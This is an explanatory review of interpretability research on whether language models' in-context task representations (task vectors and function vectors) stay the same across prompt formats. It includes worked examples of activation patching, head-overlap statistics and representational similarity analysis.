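# Format dependence of in-context learning: do task representations transfer across prompt formats?

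## Tasks set by example, and the formats they come in

In-context learning is a language model's ability to carry out a task specified in its prompt, usually through a few examples, without any change to its weights (the numbers set during training). For example, if "cold" follows "hot" and "small" follows "big" in a prompt that ends with "salty", the model will tend to continue with "sweet", even though the prompt never mentions opposites. The same task can also be posed in French, as a multiple-choice question, or as a plain request. Each way of posing the task is a prompt format, and the relation between input and output, a word and its opposite, is the same in all of them.

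Here is the antonym task in four formats, with slashes for line breaks. The first three follow the layout of prompts in *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026). The fourth is an instruction given to models in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026).

| Format | Prompt | Right continuation |
|---|---|---|
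| Open-ended, English examples | Q: hot A: cold / Q: big A: small / Q: salty A: | sweet |
| Open-ended, French examples | Q: chaud A: froid / Q: grand A: petit / Q: salé A: | sucré |
| Multiple choice | Q: hot A: ? (a) retail (b) cold (c) moving (d) flat Response: (b) / Q: salty A: ? (a) awake (b) hour (c) demand (d) sweet Response: ( | d |
| Instruction | Give me the antonym of the following word. Q: salty A: | sweet |

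A model may well get all four right, but it may or may not use the same internal process each time. Perhaps one pattern of internal activity represents "give the opposite", and all four prompts activate it. Or perhaps the model handles antonyms one way in a list of questions and answers and another way among lettered options, and the two processes have little in common except their results. Cognitive scientists have long argued that people see hot–cold and big–small as the same relation whatever format the words appear in, and that this is what lets people generalize. If a language model did the same, changing the format should not change its representation of the task.

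### From prompt to answer

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To write, it computes a probability for every possible next token, chooses a likely one, appends it and repeats. The probabilities are informative even when the answer is wrong. Llama 3.1 70B is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its weights and examine its internal activity. Opiełka and colleagues gave it a prompt that mixed antonym pairs with English–French translations and ended on "salty". The model gave a probability of 49% to "sa", the first piece of the French *salé*, and 2% to "sweet".

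Inside the model, every token position has its own vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to them. The running total at a position is the residual stream. Two kinds of component do the adding: attention heads, which bring in information from other positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position by itself. If $h_\ell$ is the vector at a position after layer $\ell$, and $a_{\ell j}$ is what head $j$ of that layer adds there, then

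$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell + \sum_j a_{\ell j}$$

Each head adds its own term to the sum, so a researcher can record that term on one prompt, insert it while the model processes another, and see the effect on the answer.

Most such experiments study the vector at the last token position, because the model computes the next token's probabilities from it. In the open-ended English prompt, that position is the colon after the final "A". Information about the task and about "salty" must reach that colon to affect the first token of the answer. In the multiple-choice prompt, the last token is an opening bracket.

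A few-shot prompt includes worked examples, and "five-shot" means there are five. Opiełka and colleagues used five examples in their open-ended prompts but three in their multiple-choice prompts, which are longer, to save computation. So even a careful comparison of question types can also vary the number of examples.

### What else changes with the format

The research covers six kinds of format change: question type, language, whether the task is given by instruction or by examples, template wording, answer labels, and number notation. These changes usually affect more than the prompt's surface form.

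Question type is probably the most drastic difference in format. An open-ended prompt requires the model to produce "sweet". A multiple-choice prompt already contains "sweet", and the correct answer is a letter, which has nothing to do with taste or opposites. The model has to compare the options, choose one, and carry its label to the end of the prompt. The choice of wrong options matters too. Opiełka and colleagues drew theirs at random from the answers to other antonym questions, so "minute" came with the options "conservative", "hour", "retail" and "awake". A model could pick "hour" because it is the only option related to "minute", without having inferred that the task is to give opposites.

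Translating a prompt changes the answer as well as the question, since "sucré" is a different token, or several, from "sweet". Translation can also introduce grammatical features that the English pairs lack, such as gender. One Spanish prompt in the same experiments pairs the masculine *inmaduro* with the feminine *madura*.

An instruction names the task, while examples leave the model to infer it and may fit more than one rule. Yang and colleagues describe a prompt that was meant to elicit the makers of products but included the pair "Hwasong-6: North Korea". The model then named a product's country instead of its maker. Examples also show what an answer should look like (one word, lower case, no explanation), which an instruction often leaves open.

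Template wording covers everything around the content, including whether the prompt has "Passage:" or "PASSAGE:", a colon or a dash, a space or a new line. It also covers rewordings of an instruction, such as "The antonym of salty is" in place of a request followed by "Q:" and "A:". That rewording is a slightly bigger change because it also turns a question into an unfinished sentence.

Answer options can be labelled with letters or numbers, or left unlabelled. Without labels, the model must reply with the word itself. Opiełka and colleagues used such a version to separate the presence of the answer in the prompt from the demand for a letter, which ordinary multiple choice combines. Formats also differ in number notation. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) applied changes such as "60%" to "60 percent" to school mathematics problems, which keeps the quantity the same but changes the tokens the model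 has to read before it can calculate.

### How far behaviour depends on format

When Yang and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B for the antonyms of a fixed set of words, its accuracy varied by up to a factor of four depending on the wording of the instruction and the number of examples.

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) made the early systematic measurement of format sensitivity in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. They tested 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks with ten randomly drawn, equivalent templates each, keeping the examples and their order fixed. The median gap between a task's accuracy under its best and worst templates was 7.5 points, and the largest, on LLaMA-2-13B, was 76. Larger models, more examples and instruction tuning (extra training on following requests) did not eliminate the effect. Templates were not simply good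 or bad in general, since one that suited a given model often did poorly with another.

Those models are long out of date. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise on newer models, including two commercial ones from 2025, using six multiple-choice benchmarks. They altered the questions without changing the correct answers and recorded the largest drop in accuracy, in percentage points, for each kind of alteration.

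| Model | Typos, spacing, lost words | Padding with stray characters | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Typos damage a prompt more than they reformat it, so the padding and paraphrase columns come closest to a change of format. Stray quotation marks and line breaks lowered the smallest Llama's score by over 20 points, while paraphrasing lowered scores by almost nothing except on GPT-5. The paraphrase results call for some caution because GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues suspect that this tidied up the questions. Taking the worst alteration in each group also makes the reported drops larger. Still, a single alteration changed the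 ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, attribute most of the variation in accuracy across prompt formats to the scoring method rather than the model. They tested Gemma 2 9B with twelve templates on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. When they scored the model by the probabilities it assigned to the listed options, accuracy ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28. When they let the model write its answer and had another language model judge it, the standard deviation fell to 0.005. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, report an even clearer case. When they asked five small open-weight models to reason before answering, average measured accuracy on the same benchmark fell from 0.80 to 0.14. The scorer was reading only the first character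 of each reply, which was now the start of a word like "Let" or "First". Searching the same replies for a stated final answer recovered about 94% of the loss.

This is a strong objection to much of the older evidence, and it also applies to experiments on models' internals, because those often score the probability of one expected token. But it doesn't fully explain away format dependence, since a fair number of individual answers can change while the average stays the same. Hua and colleagues also had people grade a sample of answers, and for 73% of the questions the verdict was the same under all twelve templates. On GPQA Diamond, a harder set of science questions, it was the same for only 52%.

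Switching between multiple-choice and open-ended questions has larger effects than rewording. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compared the two formats on questions about the news, and accuracy with options was higher by an average of 11 points for Gemini 3 Pro and 21 for GPT-4o mini. The gap also depended on language, and was 32 points for GPT-5 on Arabic questions. Gaps like these arise partly because a model can eliminate implausible options or work backwards from the listed answers. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) tested models on the same calculation problems with and without options. Accuracy was 12 to 39 points lower when models had to compute the result, though faulty answer keys account for some of the drop at the upper end of that range.

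*ClinEdge* (2026), a benchmark of difficult medical cases, suggests that multiple choice is not always easier than answering freely. It tested seven models on six cases in both formats, and 16 of the 42 pairs of verdicts disagreed. In ten of those pairs the model passed only when it answered freely, and in six only when it had options. On one case about the cervical spine, one model passed with options and all seven passed without them. The totals (8 passes with options, 12 without) don't show how often individual verdicts changed. However, six cases are very few, and some verdicts might also change between repeated runs of the same prompt.

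### Why accuracy leaves the question open

None of these measurements shows whether the model represents the task the same way across formats, because accuracy measures only whether the output was right, and different internal processes can produce the same output.

Suppose a model scores 95% on both open-ended and multiple-choice antonym questions. One set of attention heads might supply "give the opposite" in both formats, or each format might use a separate set. We can't tell which from the scores. Something like the second possibility does seem to occur. *The Geometry of Prompting* (Kirsanov, Chou and colleagues, 2025) compared the internal representations that different prompting methods produce and found distinct mechanisms behind similar performance.

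Unequal scores don't settle the question either, because a model might represent "give the opposite" identically in two formats and still do worse in one of them. It might match the answer to the wrong letter, or the signal for the task might be too weak to outweigh other associations. Yang and colleagues found evidence for the second explanation. They looked for attention heads whose output, when translated into vocabulary, includes words for the task (such as "opposite" and "reverse" for antonyms). In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, averaged over 17 tasks, 73% of these heads were common to instructions and examples, even though accuracy varied widely from prompt to prompt. The heads were more active on prompts that the model answered correctly. These results cover only this kind of head, so they don't show how much of the model's other machinery is shared.

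Testing whether task representations transfer across prompt formats requires comparing the model's internal activity under each format. Much of this work starts from function vectors, which are sums of the outputs of a few attention heads and can cause a model to perform a task.

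## Task representations and how they are found

A task representation is activity inside a model that encodes which task to do, rather than the answer to one query. In the antonym prompt, it is the activity that corresponds to "give the opposite", which would be just as useful if the last word were "tall" instead of "salty". Activity that corresponds to "sweet" is not a task representation, because "sweet" is the answer to this particular query.

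One way to look for a task representation is to train a simple classifier to predict the task from the model's activations. If the classifier succeeds, the information is present, but the model may not be using it. A more demanding test is to copy the activations into the model while it processes a prompt that doesn't specify the task, and see whether it then performs the task. Two research groups independently published experiments of this kind in 2023.

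### Task vectors

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, used prompts such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", where the correct answer is "Yellow". By the middle layers, the vector at the last arrow might hold both the rule (give the colour) and information about corn. To keep corn out of the vector, they replaced "Corn" with an irrelevant word, such as "Plum", and recorded the residual stream at the last arrow after a chosen layer. They called this recording the task vector. They then gave the model only "Corn →", with no examples, and replaced the arrow's vector at the same layer with the task vector, a technique known as activation patching. If the model answers "Yellow", the rule must have come from the task vector, while the later layers can still get the information about corn from the prompt through attention.

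The experiment covered 18 tasks with one-token answers and seven open-weight models of 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. With the patch, the models kept around 80–90% of the accuracy they had with examples in the prompt. With neither the patch nor examples, they reached only 10–20%.

Hendel and colleagues also tested prompts whose examples showed a different task from the one the patched vector encoded. In one test, the prompt's examples changed verbs to the past tense, while the vector came from examples that changed "go" to "going". The model produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time. For two other pairs of conflicting tasks, its output matched the vector's task in 77% and 78% of cases.

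A task vector is the whole residual stream at one position, so it may include a lot of information besides the task, such as the layout of the prompt. It also doesn't show which components supplied the task information.

### Function vectors, step by step

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) traced the task information to individual attention heads. They focused on heads because information from the examples can reach the last token only through attention.

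The procedure starts with clean prompts, meaning prompts with correct examples. For each task $t$, Todd and colleagues used 100 prompts of ten examples each in a "Q:" and "A:" layout, and kept only prompts that the model answered correctly. They recorded what each head added to the residual stream at the last token and took the mean. If $P_t$ is the set of clean prompts and $a_{\ell j}(p)$ is the output of head $j$ in layer $\ell$ on prompt $p$, the mean is

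$$\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j} = \frac{1}{|P_t|}\sum_{p\in P_t} a_{\ell j}(p)$$

The queries differ from prompt to prompt, so averaging mostly removes what is specific to "salty" or "tall" and keeps what the prompts have in common. The prompts share the task, but they also share the layout and the fact that the answer is a single English word, so averaging does not separate the task from the format.

The next step uses 25 corrupted prompts per task, in which each input is paired with a randomly chosen output. For example, "hot" might be paired with "flat" and "big" with "cold". The layout and kind of vocabulary stay the same, but the examples no longer follow a rule, and the model is less likely to answer the final query correctly.

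Todd and colleagues then ran the model on a corrupted prompt $\tilde p$ and replaced the output of one head with that head's clean mean. If $f(\tilde p)[y]$ is the probability of the correct answer $y$, the causal indirect effect (CIE) of the head is the change in that probability:

$$\mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j}\mid \tilde p) = f(\tilde p \mid a_{\ell j} := \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j})[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

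A head with a large positive CIE restores some of what the shuffling destroyed. The head's average indirect effect (AIE) is its CIE averaged over the corrupted prompts for each task, and then over tasks.

This example uses invented numbers for one head and a residual stream with three dimensions instead of thousands. On three clean antonym prompts, the head's outputs are (0.8, 0.1, −0.3), (1.0, 0.3, −0.1) and (0.9, 0.2, −0.2), so its clean mean is (0.9, 0.2, −0.2). On a corrupted prompt that ends with "salty", the head's output is (0.1, 0.4, 0.0), and the model gives "sweet" a probability of 4%. Replacing only that output with the clean mean raises the probability to 10%, so the CIE is 0.10 − 0.04 = 0.06. If two more corrupted antonym prompts give CIEs of 0.01 and 0.05, the head's average for antonyms is 0.04. If its averages for two other tasks are 0.05 and 0.00, its AIE across the three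 tasks is 0.03.

An AIE of 0.03 would put this head near the top in a real model. The highest value Todd and colleagues found was about 0.053 in GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and about 0.037 in Llama 2 70B, so no single head has a large effect by itself.

Finally, Todd and colleagues selected the set $\mathcal A$ of heads with the highest AIE and added up their clean means for one task. The sum is that task's function vector:

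$$v_t = \sum_{(\ell,j)\in\mathcal A} \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}$$

If the invented head above were one of two selected heads, and the other had a clean mean of (0.1, 0.5, 0.4), the antonym function vector would be (1.0, 0.7, 0.2). The selected heads are the same for every task, and only their mean outputs differ. To apply the vector, Todd and colleagues added it to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way up the model (layer 9 of 28 in GPT-J). Hendel and colleagues instead overwrote the residual stream.

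The number of heads is a practical choice. In GPT-J, using more than ten of the 448 heads helped little on most tasks. For Llama 2 70B, Todd and colleagues used 100 of 5,120. The selection rule can also vary. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) ranks heads without patching, by how far their output on task prompts departs from their expected output on ordinary text. *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning* (2025) uses every head and learns a weight for each. A function vector therefore depends partly on the method, so a finding that two formats have different function vectors may depend on how the researchers picked the heads.

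Function vectors seem to do more than shift one word's representation towards another's. If adding a fixed vector $v$ to the representation of "hot" gave "cold", then adding $v$ to "cold" would have to give "hot", since antonyms work both ways. This is only possible if $v$ is zero, yet one function vector produces antonyms in both directions. Todd and colleagues conclude that the vector triggers further computation in later layers. Consistent with this, the vector had almost no effect when they added it near the end of the model, where few layers remain to act on it.

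### How far function vectors carry over

Todd and colleagues first tested the vectors outside their original prompts on six tasks: antonyms, capitalization, capitals of countries, English–French translation, past tenses and plurals. They added each function vector to prompts with shuffled labels and to zero-shot prompts, which have no examples. They included only queries that the model got right when given ten correct examples, so the percentages measure how much of an existing ability the vector restored.

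| Model | Shuffled labels, no vector | Shuffled labels, with vector | Zero-shot, no vector | Zero-shot, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

For comparison, Todd and colleagues averaged GPT-J's whole residual stream over the clean prompts and added that average instead. This worked fairly well with shuffled labels (79.5%) but hardly at all without examples (9.5%). Selecting heads therefore made a large difference when the prompt had no examples. On 34 additional tasks, function vectors raised zero-shot accuracy to 46.1% in GPT-J and 74.2% in Llama 2 70B.

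The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. GPT-J continued 'The word "x", means' with an antonym 1.5% of the time without the antonym vector and 55.2% of the time with it. Even after "The word x can be understood as a synonym for", the model gave an antonym in 52.7% of cases when the vector was added. The results varied with the sentence and the task. With "When I think of x, I usually", accuracy was 76.1% for capitalization but only 16.1% for past tenses. The scoring was also fairly lenient, since an answer counted if it appeared anywhere in the first five tokens. Todd and colleagues also kept adding the vector at each new token.

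Some of these continuations suggest that the vectors carry more than the relation between input and output. With the English–French vector, GPT-J sometimes translated the word and then continued in French. After translating "knight" as *chevalier*, for example, it began a new sentence with *Je lis un livre*.

The test closest to a change of prompt format used 20 other templates, which varied the separators between examples and the words and symbols around each example, such as "question:" and "answer:", "x:" and "f(x):", or a bare arrow. Adding function vectors from the original template raised GPT-J's average accuracy from 32.3% to 76.2% with shuffled labels, and from 6.2% to 40.0% without examples. The raised averages are about 15 and 17 points lower than those in the table above, so even a change of prefixes and separators seems to have weakened the vectors somewhat, although Todd and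 colleagues describe the results as similar to those with the original template.

All 20 templates were open-ended. Two of them used "A:" and "B:" to label the input and the output rather than answer options. Todd and colleagues also included a lettered multiple-choice test, CommonsenseQA, as a separate task. They never added a vector from open-ended examples of a task to a multiple-choice version of the same task. Their results therefore don't show whether a vector from "Q: hot A: cold" would help a model choose the right letter or push it towards writing a word where the prompt requires a letter. Opiełka and colleagues later tested this and compared function vectors with concept vectors, which they built from heads whose activity groups prompts by concept regardless of format.

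### Function vector heads and induction heads

The experiments so far show that function vectors can make a model perform a task, but not that the model depends on the same heads when it has examples to work from. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) had attributed in-context learning mainly to a different kind of head, the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of whatever followed it. If "A B" appeared earlier and "A" has just appeared again, the head promotes "B". Three of the ten heads that Todd and colleagues selected in GPT-J also behaved this way on random repeated text, so the two accounts could have been describing much the same mechanism.

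Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function vector heads in 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. The top 2% of heads of each kind barely overlapped, and in seven of the models they didn't overlap at all. But heads' induction and function vector scores were correlated, and function vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile by induction score. An ablation experiment that disables the strongest induction heads, to see what the model can't do without them, may therefore also disable heads that carry function vectors.

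Yin and Steinhardt disabled heads by replacing their outputs with an average over many tasks. They ranked the heads on 26 tasks and measured accuracy on 19 others, with ten examples per prompt. When they disabled induction heads but spared the top 2% of function vector heads, models with more than a billion parameters lost about as much accuracy as when random heads were disabled. When they disabled function vector heads but spared the top induction heads, accuracy still fell sharply. The gap between the two effects grew with model size, and in the smallest model (70 million parameters) the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

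Yin and Steinhardt attribute the disagreement with earlier work mostly to how that work measured in-context learning. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* compared how well a model predicts the 500th token of a text with how well it predicts the 50th. In all but the smaller models, disabling induction heads affected this measure more than disabling function vector heads did. However, the measure doesn't track accuracy on tasks specified by examples very closely.

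The two kinds of head do seem to be related. In the Pythia models, which come with saved copies from different stages of training, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function vector heads around step 16,000. Many function vector heads had begun as induction heads, and Yin and Steinhardt found no heads that changed in the other direction. They speculate that the simpler induction mechanism may help a model learn the more complex one.

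### How the vectors form

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, broke function vectors down into the contributions of single examples. They worked mainly with Gemma 2 2B and computed a vector for each prompt instead of an average for each task. To isolate the contribution $v_i$ of example $i$, they blocked the last token's attention to all the other examples. The vector $v$ from the full prompt turned out to be close to a weighted sum of these parts:

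$$v \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i v_i$$

The mean cosine similarity between the two sides was at least 0.925, where 1 means they point in the same direction. Adding the weighted sum to a zero-shot prompt also had most of the real vector's effect.

Examples that identify the task more clearly contribute more. The pair "cut–cut", for instance, fits both "give the past tense" and "repeat the word", while "go–went" fits only the first. Wang and colleagues built past-tense prompts with ten examples, three of them unambiguous. Those three received 32% of the function vector heads' attention when information couldn't pass between examples, and 61% when it could.

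*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) also treats a task vector as a linear combination of the examples and conjectures that it works like a single example distilled from them. If so, some dependence on format would be unsurprising, because every example has a format.

In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) examined where in a prompt the vectors form. They used Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, and prompts that alternated between "Q:" and "A:". After the first full example, a linear classifier could identify almost perfectly which of 14 tasks a prompt contained from the activity at any of the layout tokens, including each "Q", each "A" and the line breaks. The classifier may have benefited from differences in vocabulary between tasks, but it also did well on tasks with shared vocabulary.

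In activation patching, by contrast, vectors from the colon just before the answer made the model perform the task in a zero-shot prompt, while vectors from the other layout tokens had almost no effect on most tasks. So a classifier that recognizes "antonyms" in two formats may be detecting information that doesn't affect the answer in either. The choice of position also matters when comparing formats, because the multiple-choice prompts described earlier end with a bracket and have no exact counterpart to that colon.

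### When one vector is not enough

Some tasks don't reduce to one vector at one position. On 12 of Li and colleagues' 14 tasks, vectors became more effective as the prompt included more examples. The other two tasks involved counting the colours or the fruits in a list of three words. On these, the vectors recovered less than half of the models' few-shot accuracy even after 32 examples, although the models themselves kept improving. Li and colleagues suggest that such tasks require the model to keep track of intermediate results, which a single vector may not capture.

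They also tried prompts that require several different tasks in one answer, such as an antonym followed by something else. The vector from the colon made the model do only the first task. Vectors for the later tasks formed at the commas, just before each part of the answer. Even the antonym vector was slightly different when antonyms were the first of several tasks, so what comes after the answer can alter the representation of an otherwise identical task.

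*One Task Vector is not Enough* (Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina, 2026) tested task vectors with Llama 3 8B on 3,096 tasks, many of them more open than giving antonyms or capitals. Another language model graded the answers. With a task vector, the model could turn "It's crucial to save water" into "Save water". But when the task was to categorize "Banana, Pen, Shark", it only repeated the list in different orders, though it did the task well when given examples. The answers consistently scored higher for being the right kind of answer than for being correct. The vectors seem to encode the form of the answer more reliably than the way to work it out.

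To find out why, Tikhonov and colleagues gave the model examples that turned a description of a car into a structured record with its colour, city and model name. They then measured the probability of each correct token in a new record under three conditions: no vector, a vector from the arrow before the example's record, and a vector from the matching position inside that record.

| Token to produce | No vector | Vector from the arrow | Vector from the matching position |
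|---|---|---|---|
| Field name "color" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| The car's colour | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.61 |
| Field name "city" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 |
| The car's city | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| Field name "model" | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| The car's model name | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

The vector from the arrow, where the usual method takes it, made practically no difference. The gains for field names are weak evidence of a representation for each subtask, because the names are the same in every record and the vector may just carry the next word. Colours and cities differ from car to car, so this can't explain the gains for them. For these, the vector must have carried something like "give the colour", and the model took the colour itself from the new description.

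These tests used only one model and one kind of record, but they suggest a problem for comparing formats. If one format requires a single word and another a longer answer, the model may represent the task across several positions in the second, and comparing one vector from each could miss part of what they share.

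## What it means for two formats to share a representation

Suppose a researcher extracts one function vector for antonyms from open-ended prompts and another from multiple-choice prompts. Saying that the two formats "share a representation" could mean at least four things. The same attention heads might carry the task information in both formats. The outputs of those heads might point in the same direction. Activity from one format might still make the model perform the task when the researcher inserts it into the other. Or the two vectors might have the same effect on the model's output. Each claim has its own measure, and one can be true of a pair of formats when another is not.

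| Claim | Measure | Result for perfect sharing |
|---|---|---|
| The same components are active | Overlap between two sets of heads or connections (Jaccard index) | 1 |
| Their activity points in the same direction | Cosine similarity, representational similarity analysis (RSA) | Cosine of 1 |
| Activity from one format works in the other | Patching and steering across formats | The same gain as within one format |
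| The effects on the output are the same | Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between output distributions | 0 |

### Invariance and equivariance

The strictest standard is invariance, which means that the representation doesn't change at all when the format does. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025), in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, define it for a concept such as "antonym". Let $x$ be any prompt that expresses the concept, $f(x)$ the network's representation of it, and $\mathcal T$ the set of changes that preserve the concept, such as translating the prompt or turning it into multiple choice. The representation is invariant if

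$$f(t(x)) = f(x) \quad \text{for every } t \in \mathcal T$$

Here $f$ has to be some part of the model rather than the whole, because the output is supposed to change with the format ("sweet" in one, "d" in another). The representation must also differ between concepts, since a head that produced the same vector for every prompt would satisfy the equation but be useless. No real component will satisfy the equation exactly, if only because the query word changes from prompt to prompt, so in practice invariance is a matter of degree.

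Equivariance is a weaker property: the representation changes with the format, but in a regular way. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, call a representation $\phi$ equivariant to a change $g$ if there is a map $M_g$ such that

$$\phi(gx) \approx M_g\,\phi(x) \quad \text{for every input } x$$

Invariance is the special case in which $M_g$ leaves the vector unchanged. Their inputs were images. Flipping an image, for example, changes one common kind of feature vector by reordering its entries in the same way every time. For prompts, switching to French might similarly add one fixed "French" vector to the representation of every concept.

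The map has to be simple and the same for every input. Otherwise almost any representation would count as equivariant, because if $\phi$ loses no information, one can always recover the input, change it and represent it again. Even a linear map can fit by accident. When Lenc and Vedaldi used ordinary least squares to fit about a million parameters to 1,000 images, the map overfitted badly. The risk is greater with prompt formats, because seven concepts in two formats give only seven pairs of average vectors, each with thousands of dimensions, and some linear map will usually match all seven pairs exactly. Such a map is evidence of equivariance only if it also predicts the vectors of concepts left out of the fitting.

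In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka and colleagues call function vectors equivariant because those from French prompts promote French antonyms and those from multiple-choice prompts promote the symbols used in that layout. This is a looser use of the word because it concerns the vectors' effects on the output. Regular effects don't establish that one simple map connects the vectors themselves.

### The same components

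To compare the heads that matter in two formats, researchers usually rank all heads in each format and keep the top $K$. The Jaccard index, also known as intersection over union, is the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If two sets of ten heads have five in common, the index is 5/15, or 0.33, even though half the heads in each set are shared.

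Some overlap will occur by chance. If two methods each pick $K$ of a model's $N$ heads at random, they will have $K^2/N$ heads in common on average. The probability of exactly $m$ common heads follows the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement:

$$P(m) = \frac{\binom{K}{m}\binom{N-K}{K-m}}{\binom{N}{K}}$$

Two random sets of ten heads from GPT-J's 448 would share an average of 100/448, or about 0.22 heads. They would share at least one head about 20% of the time and at least two about 2% of the time. An overlap of two heads would therefore be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, even though the Jaccard index would be only 0.11 and eight heads in each set would differ. Two random sets of 100 heads from Llama 2 70B's 5,120 would share about two on average.

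The formula assumes that every head is equally likely to make the list, so it probably underestimates the overlap expected by chance. Important heads tend to lie in certain layers, and two sets from the same few layers will overlap more than two sets from the whole model, even if they are otherwise unrelated.

The Jaccard index can also compare the connections between components, or edges, though scores for edges are usually much lower. A circuit is the subset of components or edges that accounts for a behaviour. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) compared circuits for various tasks in GPT-2 small. Every pair of circuits scored at least about 0.25 for components, even when the tasks were largely unrelated. Most unrelated pairs scored between 0.05 and 0.15 for edges. A score of 0.25 would be unremarkable for components but fairly high for edges.

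Even complete overlap would not show that the heads do the same thing in both formats. Opiełka and colleagues found three heads in Llama 3.1 70B that ranked among the ten most important in each of their three formats. Within multiple-choice prompts, the outputs of these heads grouped by concept, so they carried information about the task. But for the same concept, their outputs on open-ended and multiple-choice prompts were nearly orthogonal.

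### The same direction

The cosine similarity of vectors $u$ and $v$ is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, so it compares direction and ignores size. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for orthogonal vectors (those at right angles), and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. Random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the width of the residual stream in Llama 3.1 8B, nearly always have a cosine within 0.05 of zero. Real activations are spread less evenly across directions, but a cosine of 0.1 between two formats isn't necessarily negligible.

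A single cosine compares two vectors. RSA, a method from neuroscience, summarizes a head's behaviour over many prompts. It has four steps:

1. Run the model on prompts for several concepts in several formats, and record the head's output at the last token of each.
2. Compute the cosine for every pair of prompts and put the results in a table, the similarity matrix.
3. Build a second table of the same shape, the design matrix, with a 1 for each pair of prompts that express the same concept and a 0 for every other pair.
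4. Correlate the two tables, counting each pair once. Spearman's correlation replaces the values by their ranks first, so only their order matters.

The result is the head's concept RSA. A high score means pairs that share a concept tend to be the most similar, whatever their formats. Replacing the design matrix with one that marks pairs that share a format gives the format RSA.

Opiełka and colleagues used 1,050 prompts, which make about 550,000 pairs. Two details of their design matrices affect what the scores mean. About a third of the pairs with the same concept also have the same format, so a head that distinguishes concepts only within each format can still get a concept score above zero. Their format matrix records only question type, so it treats open-ended prompts in English and French as having the same format.

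### An example with two concepts and two formats

The following example uses invented vectors and doesn't come from any of the papers. There are two concepts, A and B, and two formats, 1 and 2. A head's output is the sum of a concept part, $a$ or $b$, and three times a format part, $f_1$ or $f_2$. All four parts have length 1 and are orthogonal to one another:

$$A_1 = a + 3f_1 \qquad A_2 = a + 3f_2 \qquad B_1 = b + 3f_1 \qquad B_2 = b + 3f_2$$

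Each output has a squared length of $1 + 9 = 10$. The dot product of $A_1$ and $A_2$ is 1, which comes from $a$, so their cosine is 0.1. The dot product of $A_1$ and $B_1$ is 9, which comes from the format, so their cosine is 0.9. The table ranks all six pairs from least to most similar and gives tied pairs their average rank.

| Pairs | In common | Cosine | Rank | Concept matrix | Format matrix |
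|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A_1$–$B_2$ and $A_2$–$B_1$ | Nothing | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| $A_1$–$A_2$ and $B_1$–$B_2$ | Concept | 0.1 | 3.5 | 1 | 0 |
| $A_1$–$B_1$ and $A_2$–$B_2$ | Format | 0.9 | 5.5 | 0 | 1 |

The pairs with the same concept have an average rank of 3.5. The other four pairs also average 3.5, so the concept RSA is exactly 0. The pairs with the same format average 5.5 and the rest average 2.5, so the format RSA is about 0.87. One might conclude from these scores that the head represents the format and ignores the concept.

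That would be wrong, because $A_1$ and $A_2$ contain the very same vector $a$. Subtracting each format's mean reveals it. The mean output in format 1 is $\tfrac12(a+b) + 3f_1$, and

$$A_1 - \left(\tfrac12(a+b) + 3f_1\right) = \tfrac12(a-b)$$

The same subtraction in format 2 turns $A_2$ into $\tfrac12(a-b)$ as well. The two vectors for concept A are now identical, as are the two for concept B, and the concept RSA rises from 0 to 1.

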